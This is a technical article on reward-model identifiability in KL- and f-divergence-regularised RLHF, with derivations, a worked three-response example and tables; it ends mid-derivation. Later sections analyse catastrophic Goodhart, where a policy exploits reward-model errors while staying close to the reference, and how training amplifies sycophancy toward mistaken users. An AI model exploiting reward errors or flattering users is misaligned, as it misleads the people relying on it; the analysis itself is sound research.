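# Identifiability and Invariance of Reward Models in KL-Regularised Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback

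## Reward models, penalties and what it means for a reward to be identified

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People compare pairs of answers to the same question, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices by giving each answer a numerical score. The language model then learns to produce answers that score well, with a penalty for departing far from its original behaviour.

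Many different reward models predict the same choices equally well, and many lead to the same trained language model. Statisticians would call the reward partially identifiable, meaning that even unlimited data would only narrow it down to a set of candidates. The size of this set depends on the kind of data and on the penalty, and it matters only for some uses of the reward.

### From comparisons to a trained policy

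Developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on example answers, so that it responds to questions instead of just continuing text. They then collect comparisons between answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many models' answers. A user asks who the president of South Africa is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma", and another names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that political positions can change. The annotator prefers the second answer.

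The question here is the prompt x, each answer is a response y, and the language model is a policy π(y|x), the probability of giving response y to prompt x. A reward model r(x,y) returns one number for each pair of prompt and response. To connect these numbers with choices, most work on RLHF assumes the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance of preferring one response to another is the logistic function σ of their reward difference:

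P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

We can picture an annotator who perceives each reward with a random error drawn from a Gumbel distribution and picks the response that looks better. When the two rewards are equal, the annotator is equally likely to pick either response. When they differ by 1, the annotator picks the higher-reward response 73 per cent of the time, and when they differ by 3, 95 per cent of the time. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

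In the last step the language model generates responses to prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm raises the probability of responses that score well. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook with the same title as the survey, points out that this set-up keeps little of ordinary reinforcement learning, because the response does not influence which prompt comes next and the reward applies to the whole response. The problem therefore has a single step, and the literature calls it a bandit problem.

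InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose training recipe became standard, used roughly 10,000 examples for the initial fine-tuning, 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning. Later recipes have many more stages. Lambert describes RLHF as now one component among several, alongside reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers and the merging of specialised models into one. Learned rewards are still used where no program can check the answer.

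### The objective and its penalty

A reward model is reliable only for responses that resemble its training data. Left to maximise the score alone, the policy can drift to responses that the reward model overrates, or collapse onto a few high scorers. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give both reasons for the usual remedy, a penalty on the distance from a reference policy π_ref, normally the model as it stood before reinforcement learning. For each prompt, training seeks the policy that maximises

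J(π) = E_π[r(x,y)] − β D_f(π, π_ref).

The first term is the expected reward. The coefficient β sets the weight of the penalty, and a larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference. D_f is an f-divergence, a measure of difference between two policies built from the density ratio ρ = π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x):

D_f(π, π_ref) = E_{π_ref}[f(ρ)],

where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0, strictly convex around 1. If the two policies agree, every ratio is 1 and the penalty vanishes. The full objective averages J over prompts. A policy free to choose its probabilities for each prompt separately can maximise each term alone, so the theory can take one prompt at a time. Real networks share parameters across prompts, and for them this is an idealisation.

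*Beyond Reverse KL* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) includes a table of common choices of f that later papers have reused. The last column below gives the slope at zero, which is the limit of f'(u) as u falls to 0.

| Penalty | f(u) | f'(u) | Slope at zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | u log u | log u + 1 | −∞ |
| Forward KL | −log u | −1/u | −∞ |
| Jensen-Shannon | u log u − (u + 1) log((u + 1)/2) | log(2u/(1 + u)) | −∞ |
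| Chi-squared | (u − 1)² | 2(u − 1) | −2 |
| Total variation | half the distance from u to 1 | ½ above 1, −½ below 1 | −½ |

Reverse KL is the default, and the unqualified term "the KL penalty" refers to it. Wang and colleagues looked for alternatives because reverse KL tends to concentrate the policy on few kinds of answer. Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF*, cite a different concern, that the policy can still exploit errors in the reward model under reverse KL. They prove performance guarantees for a family of penalties at once.

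The finite slopes in the table depend on which version of f is used. Adding k(u − 1) to f adds k to f' everywhere but leaves the divergence unchanged, because density ratios average to 1 under π_ref. Only the rise in f' between a ratio of zero and the ratios the policy uses matters, so the −2 for chi-squared has no meaning on its own. For the first three penalties, that rise is infinite.

### A running example

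Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C. The reference policy gives them probabilities π_ref = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), their rewards are r = (1, 0, −2), and β = 1. Under the Bradley-Terry model, annotators prefer A to B 73 per cent of the time, B to C 88 per cent and A to C 95 per cent.

The reference policy has an expected reward of 0.1 and no penalty. A policy that always answers A has a reward of 1 and density ratios of (2, 0, 0). Its penalty is 0.69 under reverse KL, 0.43 under Jensen-Shannon, 0.5 under total variation, 1 under chi-squared and infinite under forward KL. Subtracting the penalty from the reward gives a score of 0.31 under reverse KL, which is better than the reference policy's 0.1, and 0 under chi-squared, which is worse.

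Giving B zero probability is not optimal under reverse KL. Moving one percentage point of probability from A to B lowers the reward by 0.01 and the penalty by about 0.05. The reduction in penalty per unit of probability moved grows without limit as the amount moved shrinks, so no reward gap can justify leaving a response at exactly zero. Under chi-squared or total variation, this reduction per unit is bounded, so the best policy gives some response zero probability when the reward gap is large enough.

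### Invariance and equivalence classes

Adding 5 to all three rewards gives (6, 5, 3). The differences between rewards stay the same, so the Bradley-Terry probabilities do too. Because each policy's probabilities sum to 1, the objective J rises by 5 for every policy, and the best policy is unchanged. The argument about J doesn't depend on f, so it holds for any penalty.

A change to the reward is an invariance of an object if it leaves that object unchanged. All rewards that yield the same object form an equivalence class. If every class has only one member, the object identifies the reward completely. Otherwise the reward is identifiable only up to its class, so an observer can determine the class but not which of its members is the actual reward.

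The change in the example is a prompt-only shift, which adds to the reward a quantity c(x) that may depend on the prompt but not on the response. Rafailov and colleagues call two rewards equivalent if they differ by such a shift, and prove that equivalent rewards give the same preference probabilities and, under the reverse KL penalty, the same optimal policy. Wu and colleagues note that equivalent rewards also give the same optimal policy under the general f-divergences they study. Rafailov and colleagues already described the ambiguity in preferences as well known, and *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) remarks that it should not surprise the reader.

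A reward model's score of 1 can be interpreted only by comparison with the scores of other responses to the same prompt. Developers often fix the level of the rewards by convention, such as by making them average zero. This selects one reward function from the equivalence class and helps with estimation, but it adds no information about what annotators value.

The size of the class depends as much on the assumed model of the annotators as on the data. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) studies reward models that learn a mean reward and a standard deviation for each response, to represent disagreement among annotators. The probability of a preference then depends on the difference in means divided by the combined spread. Multiplying all means and standard deviations by the same positive number leaves every probability unchanged. The scale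 of the reward is therefore undetermined as well as its level, whereas only the level is undetermined under Bradley-Terry, where the noise is fixed.

They solve this by adding a second kind of data, labels on individual responses that record whether quality exceeds a low threshold τ₁ and whether it exceeds a higher threshold τ₂. Let z₁ and z₂ be the standard normal quantiles of the two probabilities of exceeding them. The standard deviation is then uniquely determined as s = (τ₂ − τ₁)/(z₁ − z₂), and the mean as τ₁ + s·z₁. This recovers both level and scale, but only relative to the thresholds. In their experiments the labels came from other reward models or from language models acting as judges, so the recovered scale partly depends on those models.

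### When the ambiguity makes no difference

Ambiguity in the reward does not matter if every reward in the class leads to the same outcome. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) turned this observation into a general framework in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. They follow a tradition in econometrics of describing all the answers the data allow, rather than adding assumptions until only one remains.

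They treat a data source as a function S that takes the true reward to whatever an unlimited supply of data would show. For pairwise comparisons, S(r) is the full list of preference probabilities. A sensible learner ends up with some reward r' for which S(r') = S(r), and the data cannot say more. They treat a use of the reward in the same way, as a function U whose output someone wants, such as the optimal policy. Each function sorts all possible rewards into its own equivalence classes. The source suffices for the use exactly when

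S(r₁) = S(r₂) implies U(r₁) = U(r₂), for all rewards r₁ and r₂.

In other words, every class of the source must fit inside a single class of the use. Computation cannot remove ambiguity, because anything calculated from an object alone has at least that object's invariances. If an intermediate quantity is too ambiguous for a purpose, so is everything derived from it alone.

Suppose that annotators in the running example never err, so the data show only that A ranks above B and B above C. This order is enough to identify the single best response, but not the optimal policy under a reverse KL penalty. Rewards of (1, 0.9, −2) would produce the same order but a policy that gives B much more probability. Bradley-Terry annotators, who do err, would distinguish the two cases. They prefer A to B 73 per cent of the time under the original rewards and about 52 per cent under the new ones. Noisy comparisons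 contain strictly more information than noiseless ones because the error rate depends on the size of the reward gap. Skalse and colleagues prove a result of this kind for comparisons between sequences of actions. The extra information is fragile, since it depends on the errors having exactly the assumed form and on each comparison being repeated often enough to measure its error rate.

Most of their catalogue concerns tasks with many steps, where further invariances appear, such as potential shaping (adding to each step's reward the change in value of some function of the state). For a fixed environment, most of the data sources they examine suffice for computing an optimal policy, with noiseless comparisons the notable exception. But a source that suffices in the training environment may guarantee nothing when the learned reward is used in a different one. If the reward may depend on the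 next state, and the source fixes only its average over possible next states, the learned reward can take arbitrary average values wherever the new environment behaves differently from the old one.

The framework's originators acknowledge its main limits. It assumes infinite data and a correct model of how people produce the data, and neither assumption holds for real annotators. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) adds that the condition is hard to verify except in simple cases and gives only a yes-or-no answer. If annotators in the running example compare A with B and never see C, their comparisons don't constrain the reward of C, and the answer is no whether the plausible values for C span a narrow range or a wide one.

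Lazzati and Metelli replace the test with a measure of how uninformative the data are for a given purpose. They collect all rewards consistent with the data into a "feasible set", define a loss for each decision under each reward, and choose the decision whose worst loss over the set is smallest. That worst loss is the measure. It seems better than the exact test for deciding whether to buy more data, but the exact test is still the right tool for finding out what a given kind of data could ever reveal.

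### Three questions that look like one

Discussions of RLHF often move between three different questions about the reward.

What the comparisons determine about the reward depends on the annotators and the model of their choices, not on π_ref, β or the penalty. In the running example, preference rates of 73, 88 and 95 per cent determine the differences in reward between A, B and C, but not their common level.

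The optimal policy depends on the reward, π_ref, β and f, but not on the annotators. It can depend on less of the reward than the comparisons determine. For example, if the penalty allows zero probability and the optimal policy already gives C zero probability, lowering C's reward further changes the preference rates but not the policy.

An observer can infer the reward from a finished policy only up to the transformations that leave the optimal policy unchanged. Skalse and colleagues note that their theorem on optimal policies describes both the ambiguity in the reward that an application can tolerate and the ambiguity that remains after a demonstration. The observer also has to know the reference policy, the penalty and its coefficient, and has to assume that training came close to the optimum. Even then, the observer recovers the reward used in training, which may differ from what the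 annotators wanted.

With Bradley-Terry data and a reverse KL penalty, all three questions happen to have the same ideal answer, which is the reward up to a shift that depends only on the prompt. Direct preference optimisation, which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, relies on this coincidence. The coincidence probably also explains why people conflate the questions.

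*EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) shows how to transform the reward for one f-divergence so that a different divergence yields the identical policy. The same policy can therefore be optimal for quite different rewards under different penalties. Where an optimal policy gives two responses positive probability and f is smooth, their reward gap equals β times the difference in f' between their density ratios. Suppose training doubles one response's probability and halves another's, with β = 1. The reward gap is then 0.69 if the penalty is Jensen-Shannon, 1.39 if it is reverse KL, 1.5 if it is forward KL, and 3 if it is chi-squared.

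## The reverse KL penalty in single-step problems

Under the reverse KL penalty, the optimal policy has an explicit formula that shows which changes to the reward alter that policy. The objective is older than RLHF. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) traces it to work on optimal control from 2005 and 2007, which researchers adopted for fine-tuning language models in 2019. The same objective applies when the reward comes from a program that checks answers and, as *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) points out, only the source of the reward differs.

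### Deriving the optimal policy

Take a single prompt x with finitely many responses, and suppose that π_ref gives every response positive probability (it has "full support"). The reverse KL penalty is the average of log ρ under the trained policy, so the objective is

J(π) = Σ_y π(y|x) [ r(x,y) − β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) ].

The probabilities must sum to 1. *EXACT* (2026), a paper on adapting a model's answers to individual users, handles this constraint with a Lagrange multiplier λ. Setting the derivative with respect to π(y|x) to zero gives

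r(x,y) − β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) − β + λ = 0,

and solving for the probability gives

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) · exp((λ − β)/β).

The last factor is the same for every response, so it must be whatever number makes the probabilities sum to 1. Writing it as 1/Z(x), we get

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x), where Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β).

J is strictly concave, so no other policy does as well.

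In the running example, π_ref = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), r = (1, 0, −2) and β = 1. Multiplying each reference probability by the exponential of the response's reward gives 1.359, 0.3 and 0.027. These add up to Z = 1.686, and dividing by Z gives π* = (0.806, 0.178, 0.016). Response C has the lowest reward but keeps a small positive probability, as it must under this penalty.

The formula has the same form as Bayes' rule. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, treat π_ref as a prior over responses, exp(r/β) as the evidence for each response, and π* as the posterior. On this reading, a reward has meaning only as a factor that multiplies the odds of one response against another. The odds of A against B start at 5 to 3, or 1.67, and a reward gap of 1 multiplies them by e to give 4.53, the ratio of 0.806 to 0.178.

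*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a monograph on deep learning theory, observes that if π_ref gives a response zero probability, the optimal policy does too, however high the response's reward. The formula describes the optimum of the objective, so the target is the same for every training algorithm, which Tan and Hong (2025) stress as a strength in *A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models*. But practical algorithms such as PPO and GRPO optimise approximations to the objective, and the derivation doesn't guarantee that they reach the target.

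### How far a policy falls short

Rearranging the formula expresses the reward in terms of the optimal policy:

r(x,y) = β log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

Substitute this into J for an arbitrary policy π. The terms in log π_ref cancel, leaving

J(π) = β log Z(x) − β KL(π, π*),

where KL(π, π*) is the average under π of log(π/π*). This divergence is zero when the two policies are equal and positive otherwise. The highest attainable value of the objective is therefore β log Z(x), and every other policy falls short of it by

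J(π*) − J(π) = β KL(π, π*).

This is a second proof, without calculus, that π* is the unique optimum. *RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm* (Tang, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proves the identity for the objective averaged over prompts.

In the running example, the best possible score is log 1.686, or 0.522. The reference policy scores 0.1, and its KL divergence from π* is 0.422, exactly the difference between its score and the best. The policy that always answers A scores 0.307. Its divergence from π* is −log 0.806, or 0.216, which again equals the difference from the best score, up to rounding.

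By the identity, maximising reward is equivalent to bringing the policy as close as possible to the target π*. The identity also gives the loss from training with the wrong reward. If a developer optimises r' perfectly and obtains π', the loss measured by the intended reward r is β KL(π', π*).

### Which rewards share an optimal policy

Adding a prompt-only shift c(x) to the reward leaves the best policy unchanged under any penalty. For reverse KL, this follows directly from the formula, because the shift multiplies both Z(x) and every term exp(r/β) at prompt x by exp(c(x)/β), and these factors cancel.

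The converse is what makes the reward identifiable. Suppose that r₁ and r₂ have the same optimal policy π*, with the same β and the same full-support π_ref. The rearranged formula holds for each of them:

r₁(x,y) − β log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) = β log Z₁(x),

r₂(x,y) − β log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) = β log Z₂(x).

Subtracting one equation from the other gives r₁(x,y) − r₂(x,y) = β log(Z₁(x)/Z₂(x)), and the right-hand side doesn't depend on the response. So two rewards share an optimal policy if and only if they differ by a shift that depends only on the prompt. Under other penalties, two rewards can share an optimal policy without differing by such a shift, if the penalty allows an optimal policy to give some responses zero probability.

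Each condition in the converse is necessary. If π_ref gave C zero probability, C's reward could be anything. If the two reference policies differed, different rewards could produce the same trained policy. For instance, rewards of about (1.41, −0.11, −2.51) with a uniform reference policy produce the same policy, (0.806, 0.178, 0.016), as the original rewards do with the original reference. The reward gap between A and B is 1.51 with the uniform reference and 1 with the original, so someone who sees only the trained policy and guesses the wrong reference will misjudge how much better A is.

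Tang and colleagues turned the theorem into a training method. At the optimum, r − β log(π/π_ref) is the same for every response to a given prompt, a property they call generation consistency. Their loss is the variance of this quantity across responses. Adding a constant does not change a variance, so the method does not need to estimate Z(x), and a prompt-only shift in the reward leaves the loss unchanged. The loss is zero only at π*, even when another policy generated the responses, provided that policy can produce every response π_ref can. In a small test where the reference policy supplied all the data, their method converged to π*, but an ordinary policy gradient with a KL penalty did not.

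### Rescaling the reward

The formula for π* contains r and β only through the ratio r/β, so multiplying the reward by a positive number a has the same effect on π* as dividing β by a. If the developer multiplies β by a as well, the objective becomes aJ(π) for every policy, so π* stays the same, as Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) also note in *Policy Optimization with Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings*.

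The theorem extends to different penalty coefficients. The pairs (r₁, β₁) and (r₂, β₂) give the same optimal policy exactly when r₁/β₁ − r₂/β₂ depends only on the prompt. An observer who knows the trained policy but not β can therefore recover the reward gaps only up to a common factor.

Scaling the reward without scaling β changes the policy. Doubling the rewards in the running example to (2, 0, −4) moves the optimal policy from (0.806, 0.178, 0.016) to (0.924, 0.075, 0.001), just as halving β would. The value of β therefore means little without the scale of the rewards. Setting β = 0.1 gives a weak penalty for a reward model whose scores span 20 points and a fairly strong one for a model whose scores span 0.2.

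Even when the scale of the reward is fixed, β is hard to interpret. Dymetman works this out for a checker that gives 1 to correct responses and 0 to the rest. If the reference policy is correct with probability A₁, the optimal policy is correct with probability μ when

1/β = log(μ/(1 − μ)) + log((1 − A₁)/A₁).

To be right 90 per cent of the time, a model that starts at 10 per cent needs a β of about 0.23, and one that starts at 50 per cent needs about 0.45. A model that starts at 90 per cent needs no change, which corresponds to an infinite β. Dymetman suggests choosing μ and deriving β from it, which requires estimating A₁.

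Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) note in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that developers often adjust β during training to hold the KL divergence near a target. Scaling the reward then has no effect on π*. The divergence of π* from π_ref depends only on r/β and rises as β falls, so a given target fixes the ratio, and a reward ten times larger leads to a β ten times larger. Adjusting β in this way also makes the reward less identifiable, because its scale can no longer be recovered from the policy.

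### Transformations that keep the ranking

The case of annotators who never err showed that a correct ranking does not determine the optimal policy under a KL penalty. Raising A's reward from 1 to 3 does not change the ranking of the three responses, but it moves the optimal policy to (0.968, 0.029, 0.003), making B about one-sixth as likely as before. The table below gives the optimal policy for several rewards with the same ranking, all with β = 1. The last column gives the shortfall from optimising the altered reward when the intended reward is (1, 0, −2).

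| Reward for A, B, C | Change | Optimal policy | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, −2) | None | (0.806, 0.178, 0.016) | 0 |
| (6, 5, 3) | Add 5 | (0.806, 0.178, 0.016) | 0 |
| (2, 0, −4) | Double | (0.924, 0.075, 0.001) | 0.06 |
| (3, 0, −2) | Raise A | (0.968, 0.029, 0.003) | 0.12 |
| (1, 0.9, −2) | Raise B | (0.640, 0.347, 0.013) | 0.08 |
| (0.73, 0.50, 0.12) | Logistic function | (0.591, 0.281, 0.128) | 0.21 |

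For comparison, leaving the model untrained loses 0.42. Passing the rewards through the logistic function, a natural way to confine them between 0 and 1, loses half of what training could have gained. Much of that loss comes from scale, since the logistic function squeezes a range of 3 into about 0.6, and a smaller β would recover some of it. No choice of β recovers all of it, because the gap between B and C is twice the gap between A and B in the original reward but only about 1.6 times as large after the transformation.

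In general, applying an increasing function g to the reward leaves π* unchanged only if g shifts the rewards of all responses to a given prompt by the same amount, so that g(r(x,y)) − r(x,y) does not depend on y. Developers who calibrate or squash a reward before training therefore change the target policy unless their transformation meets this condition.

Rewards with only two values are a special case. Any increasing function of a 0-or-1 reward is equivalent to a positive rescaling plus a shift, because two points always lie on a straight line. Applying such a function to a correctness checker's reward can therefore change only the effective β.

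The change in a ranking-preserving transformation can even reverse the direction of training. With rewards of (1, 0, −2), training reduces B's probability from 0.3 to 0.178. With (1, 0.9, −2), it raises it to 0.347. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives an exact expression for such changes, as a covariance under the reference policy. In the notation used here, for any type of behaviour b,

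π*(b|x) − π_ref(b|x) = Cov_ref(1_b, exp(r/β)) / Z(x),

where 1_b is 1 for responses that show the behaviour and 0 for the rest. A behaviour becomes more common exactly when its responses have an above-average value of exp(r/β). Because the exponential gives so much weight to high rewards, a few extreme scores can decide the matter. The paper's concern is sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with a user who is mistaken. Even if answers that correct the user score higher on average, a handful of sycophantic answers with very high scores can make sycophancy more common after training. A check of average scores, or of how often the reward model ranks a pair correctly, could miss this.

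### Training without a penalty, and best-of-n selection

When β = 0, there is no penalty for moving away from the starting policy, and a policy is optimal exactly when it uses only the highest-reward responses. In the running example, the only optimal policy under every reward in the table is to always answer A. Two rewards are equivalent whenever they have the same best responses at each prompt, so the equivalence class is very large. Korbak and colleagues argue that the resulting loss of diversity is a fault of the objective, not the reward model, because it would occur even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly.

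When several responses tie for the highest reward, there are many optimal policies at β = 0 but only one at a small positive β. Suppose that A and B both have a reward of 1. With no penalty, any split between them is optimal. With a small positive β, the optimal policy keeps the reference policy's 5 to 3 ratio of A to B, so it approaches (0.625, 0.375, 0) as β approaches 0. For a correctness checker, Dymetman proves that the limit is the reference policy conditioned on being correct, which he calls the filtered model. Of all policies that are always correct, this one is closest to the reference in KL divergence.

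The indifference at β = 0 concerns only the optimum, and two rewards with the same best responses may be very different to learn from. Yamashita and colleagues compare two rewards for a program that must pass many tests: an all-or-nothing reward, which gives a point only if every test passes, and a fractional reward, which gives the fraction of tests passed. If some program passes every test, both rewards have the same best responses. In a toy task with 60 tests, they trained a policy with GRPO until it had a 90 per cent chance of writing a fully correct program or had sampled 512,000 programs. None of the 15 runs with the all-or-nothing reward reached 90 per cent, while 7 of the 15 with the fractional reward did. A policy that rarely produces a correct program gets almost no information from the all-or-nothing reward.

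Best-of-n selection uses more of the reward than this, but less than KL-penalised training. It samples n responses from π_ref and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* treats both methods as ways of reweighting the reference policy towards high-reward responses, with the strength set by n in best-of-n and by the penalty coefficient in KL-penalised training. But the magnitudes of the rewards don't affect best-of-n. With n = 2 in the running example, the result is C only if both samples are C, which has probability 0.04. It is A if at least one sample is A, which has probability 0.75, and B with the remaining probability of 0.21. These probabilities are the same for all six rewards in the table.

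The best-of-n distribution also determines the ranking when no two responses tie. For n of 2 or more, the density ratio rises with a response's rank. In the example, the ratios are 1.5 for A, 0.7 for B and 0.2 for C. An observer who knows π_ref can therefore infer the order of the responses, but not the sizes of the reward gaps. So good results in best-of-n selection show only that a reward model ranks responses well, and the model could still do badly as a target for KL-penalised training.

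### Policies that a network can represent

The two-way theorem assumes that training can set the probability of each response separately. A neural network has far fewer parameters than there are possible prompt-response pairs, so it can represent only some policies.

The harmless transformations also leave the best policy within a restricted set unchanged. A prompt-only shift adds the same constant to every policy's score, and joint rescaling of r and β multiplies every score by the same factor. The shortfall identity also extends to restricted sets. Dymetman shows that, within any set of policies, maximising J is equivalent to minimising KL(π, π*). Two rewards with the same unrestricted optimum therefore have the same best policy in every restricted set.

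The converse can fail. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, use a one-parameter family of policies over three responses, with probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. The reference policy is θ = 0, which gives each response a probability of one third. If the rewards are (0, 0, 5) and β = 1, the best unrestricted policy gives the third response a probability of 0.987. Within the family, however, the third response is most likely at θ = 0, where the penalty is also zero. The reference policy is therefore the best choice in the family at every β, both for these rewards and for (0, 0, 0), although the two don't differ by a shift.

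Gopalan and colleagues describe the general pattern for large β, where the policy stays close to the reference. Two rewards that differ by δ(x,y) then have the same best policy, to a good approximation, exactly when

Σ_x p(x) Σ_y δ(x,y) ∇π_ref(y|x) = 0,

where p(x) is the frequency of the prompt in training and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the network's parameters. Prompt-only shifts always satisfy this, because the probabilities at each prompt sum to 1 and so their gradients sum to zero. With d parameters the condition amounts to at most d equations, and if there are m pairs of prompt and response, at least m − d independent changes to the reward satisfy it. Some of these changes raise the reward at one prompt and are cancelled by a change at another, so even the mix of training prompts affects which rewards are interchangeable. For a real network, a trained policy probably contains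 much less information about the reward than the ideal theorem suggests.

The scale of the reward also matters more when the policy is restricted. Dymetman gives a small example with sequences of three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2, in which a sequence is correct if its first and last tokens match. Nine of the 27 sequences are correct. The trained policy chooses each token based only on the one before it, so it can't use the first token when choosing the last. Without this restriction, lowering β would bring the optimum close to the filtered model, which spreads its probability over all nine correct sequences. The restricted policy instead put 97 per cent of its probability on the three sequences 000, 111 and 222 when 1/β was 5, and 97 per cent on 000 alone when 1/β was 10. Multiplying a correctness reward by 10 at fixed β would have the same effect as dividing β by 10.

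Dymetman suggests that this explains the loss of diversity that several groups have observed in models trained on checkable answers. A network can easily memorise one correct answer but has difficulty keeping the right proportions among all of them. He presents the argument as a qualitative prediction, not a theorem about large models, which can retain the first token of a sequence.

### Infinitely many responses

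If responses can be arbitrarily long, there are infinitely many of them, and the sum Z(x) may be infinite. It is finite whenever the reward is bounded above. Otherwise, whether the sum is finite depends on how quickly very high rewards become rare under the reference policy.

Let P(r > t) be the probability that a response sampled from π_ref has a reward above t. The reward distribution is heavy-tailed if, for every s > 0, e^(st) P(r > t) grows without limit as t increases, which means that P(r > t) decays more slowly than any exponential function. Since Z(x) is at least e^(t/β) P(r > t) for every t, a heavy-tailed reward makes Z(x) infinite for every β. The formula for π* is then undefined, and there is no optimal policy for two rewards to share.

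Kwa and colleagues prove that the penalty fails when the reward is heavy-tailed with a finite mean. For any numbers M and ε, some policy then has a mean reward above M and a KL divergence from π_ref below ε. To construct one, they pick a high threshold t and raise the total probability of rewards above t to c/t, for a constant c. The added probability falls on rewards above t, so the mean reward rises by at least c in the limit as t grows. The KL divergence is at most about (c/t) log(1/P(r > t)), which shrinks to zero because the logarithm grows more slowly than t.

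Suppose that P(r > t) = 1/t³ for t above 1. Raising the probability of rewards above 1,000 from one in a billion to one in a hundred increases the mean reward by about 15 and gives a KL divergence of about 0.15. Raising the probability of rewards above a million to one in 100,000 increases the mean by the same amount, with a divergence of about 0.0003.

Kwa and colleagues write the learned reward as U = V + X, where V is the true value of a response and X is the reward model's error. If V is light-tailed but the errors make U heavy-tailed, some policies achieve an arbitrarily high expected U while their KL divergence from the reference policy approaches zero and their expected V becomes no better than the reference policy's. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after the principle that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. In this case, a small KL divergence is not evidence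 that the policy has improved or that it isn't exploiting the reward model.

They also prove a reassuring counterpart, that the true value achieved by the optimal policy grows without limit as β falls to zero if V and X are light-tailed and independent and V has no upper limit. The optimum must exist at every small β, which requires somewhat more than the absence of a heavy tail. When P(r > t) = e^(−t), for instance, Z is finite only for β above 1. Tails as thin as those of a normal distribution avoid this problem. The independence assumption is a greater weakness, and they say that it seems to fail in practice.

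It is not clear how much of this applies to language models. A model with a limited context window has finitely many possible responses, so its rewards have an upper limit, Z is finite and the two-way theorem holds. The heavy-tail result matters only if rewards are heavy-tailed up to very large values. Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. On responses written by a chat model, the larger model's scores were roughly normally distributed. Its scores on random strings of tokens were harder to classify, though consistent with a light tail. A search for high-scoring strings found none worth exploiting. Using the best of them 1 per cent of the time would produce a KL divergence of 13.35 and raise the mean reward by less than 0.03.

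The paper also concedes that the bad policies it constructs are only one family among many with high scores. Which of these policies a training run finds depends on the algorithm, and the paper considers it more likely that the reward and the KL divergence would both grow large. Its firmest conclusion is that the KL penalty alone can't explain why RLHF works despite errors in the reward models.

An upper limit on the reward rules out the problem, but imposing one is an increasing transformation that isn't a shift, so it changes the target policy wherever it has any effect. This change is an improvement where extreme scores are mostly errors, but it does harm where they are real. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading system whose profits have been clipped, so that its reward doesn't reflect the full size of very large gains or losses.

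## Penalties that keep every response possible

A prompt-only shift adds the same amount to every policy's score, so it never changes which policies are optimal, whatever the penalty. This holds even if f is nonconvex, several policies tie for the best score, or the penalty is not an f-divergence. Wu and colleagues state this invariance as a theorem with conditions on π_ref and f, which they need only because their proof uses an explicit formula for the optimal policy.

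Under reverse KL, the converse also holds: two rewards with the same optimal policy differ only by a prompt-only shift, because an observer can recover every reward difference at a prompt from the policy. The same is true for other choices of f if the penalty never lets an optimal policy give a response zero probability.

### Deriving the optimal policy

For a single prompt, training maximises J(π) subject to two constraints: the probabilities sum to 1, and none of them is negative. Wang and colleagues attach a multiplier to each constraint. In the notation used here, λ belongs to the sum and ν(y) to the requirement that π(y|x) be at least zero, which gives the Lagrangian

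L = Σ_y π(y|x) r(x,y) − β Σ_y π_ref(y|x) f(ρ(y)) − λ(Σ_y π(y|x) − 1) + Σ_y ν(y) π(y|x).

An optimal policy must satisfy the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions, the standard requirements for an optimum under inequality constraints. Apart from the original constraints, they are

r(x,y) − β f'(ρ(y)) − λ + ν(y) = 0, ν(y) ≥ 0, and ν(y) π(y|x) = 0.

The quantity r(x,y) − β f'(ρ(y)) is the net value of giving response y a little more probability, after the extra penalty. If two responses with positive probability had different net values, moving probability to the one with the higher net value would improve the score. At the optimum, all responses with positive probability therefore have the same net value, λ. For a response with zero probability, ν(y) is the amount by which its net value falls below λ. The third condition, complementary slackness, makes ν(y) zero for every response with positive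 probability.

If the slope at zero is −∞, the net value of an unused response is infinitely high and can't fall short of anything. The optimal policy then uses every response that π_ref does, and every ν(y) is zero. When f' has an inverse, we can solve for the policy:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) (f')⁻¹((r(x,y) − λ(x))/β),

where λ(x) is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1.

Under forward KL, f'(u) = −1/u, so (f')⁻¹(s) = −1/s. In the running example, with π_ref = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), r = (1, 0, −2) and β = 1, λ has to satisfy

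0.5/(λ − 1) + 0.3/λ + 0.2/(λ + 2) = 1.

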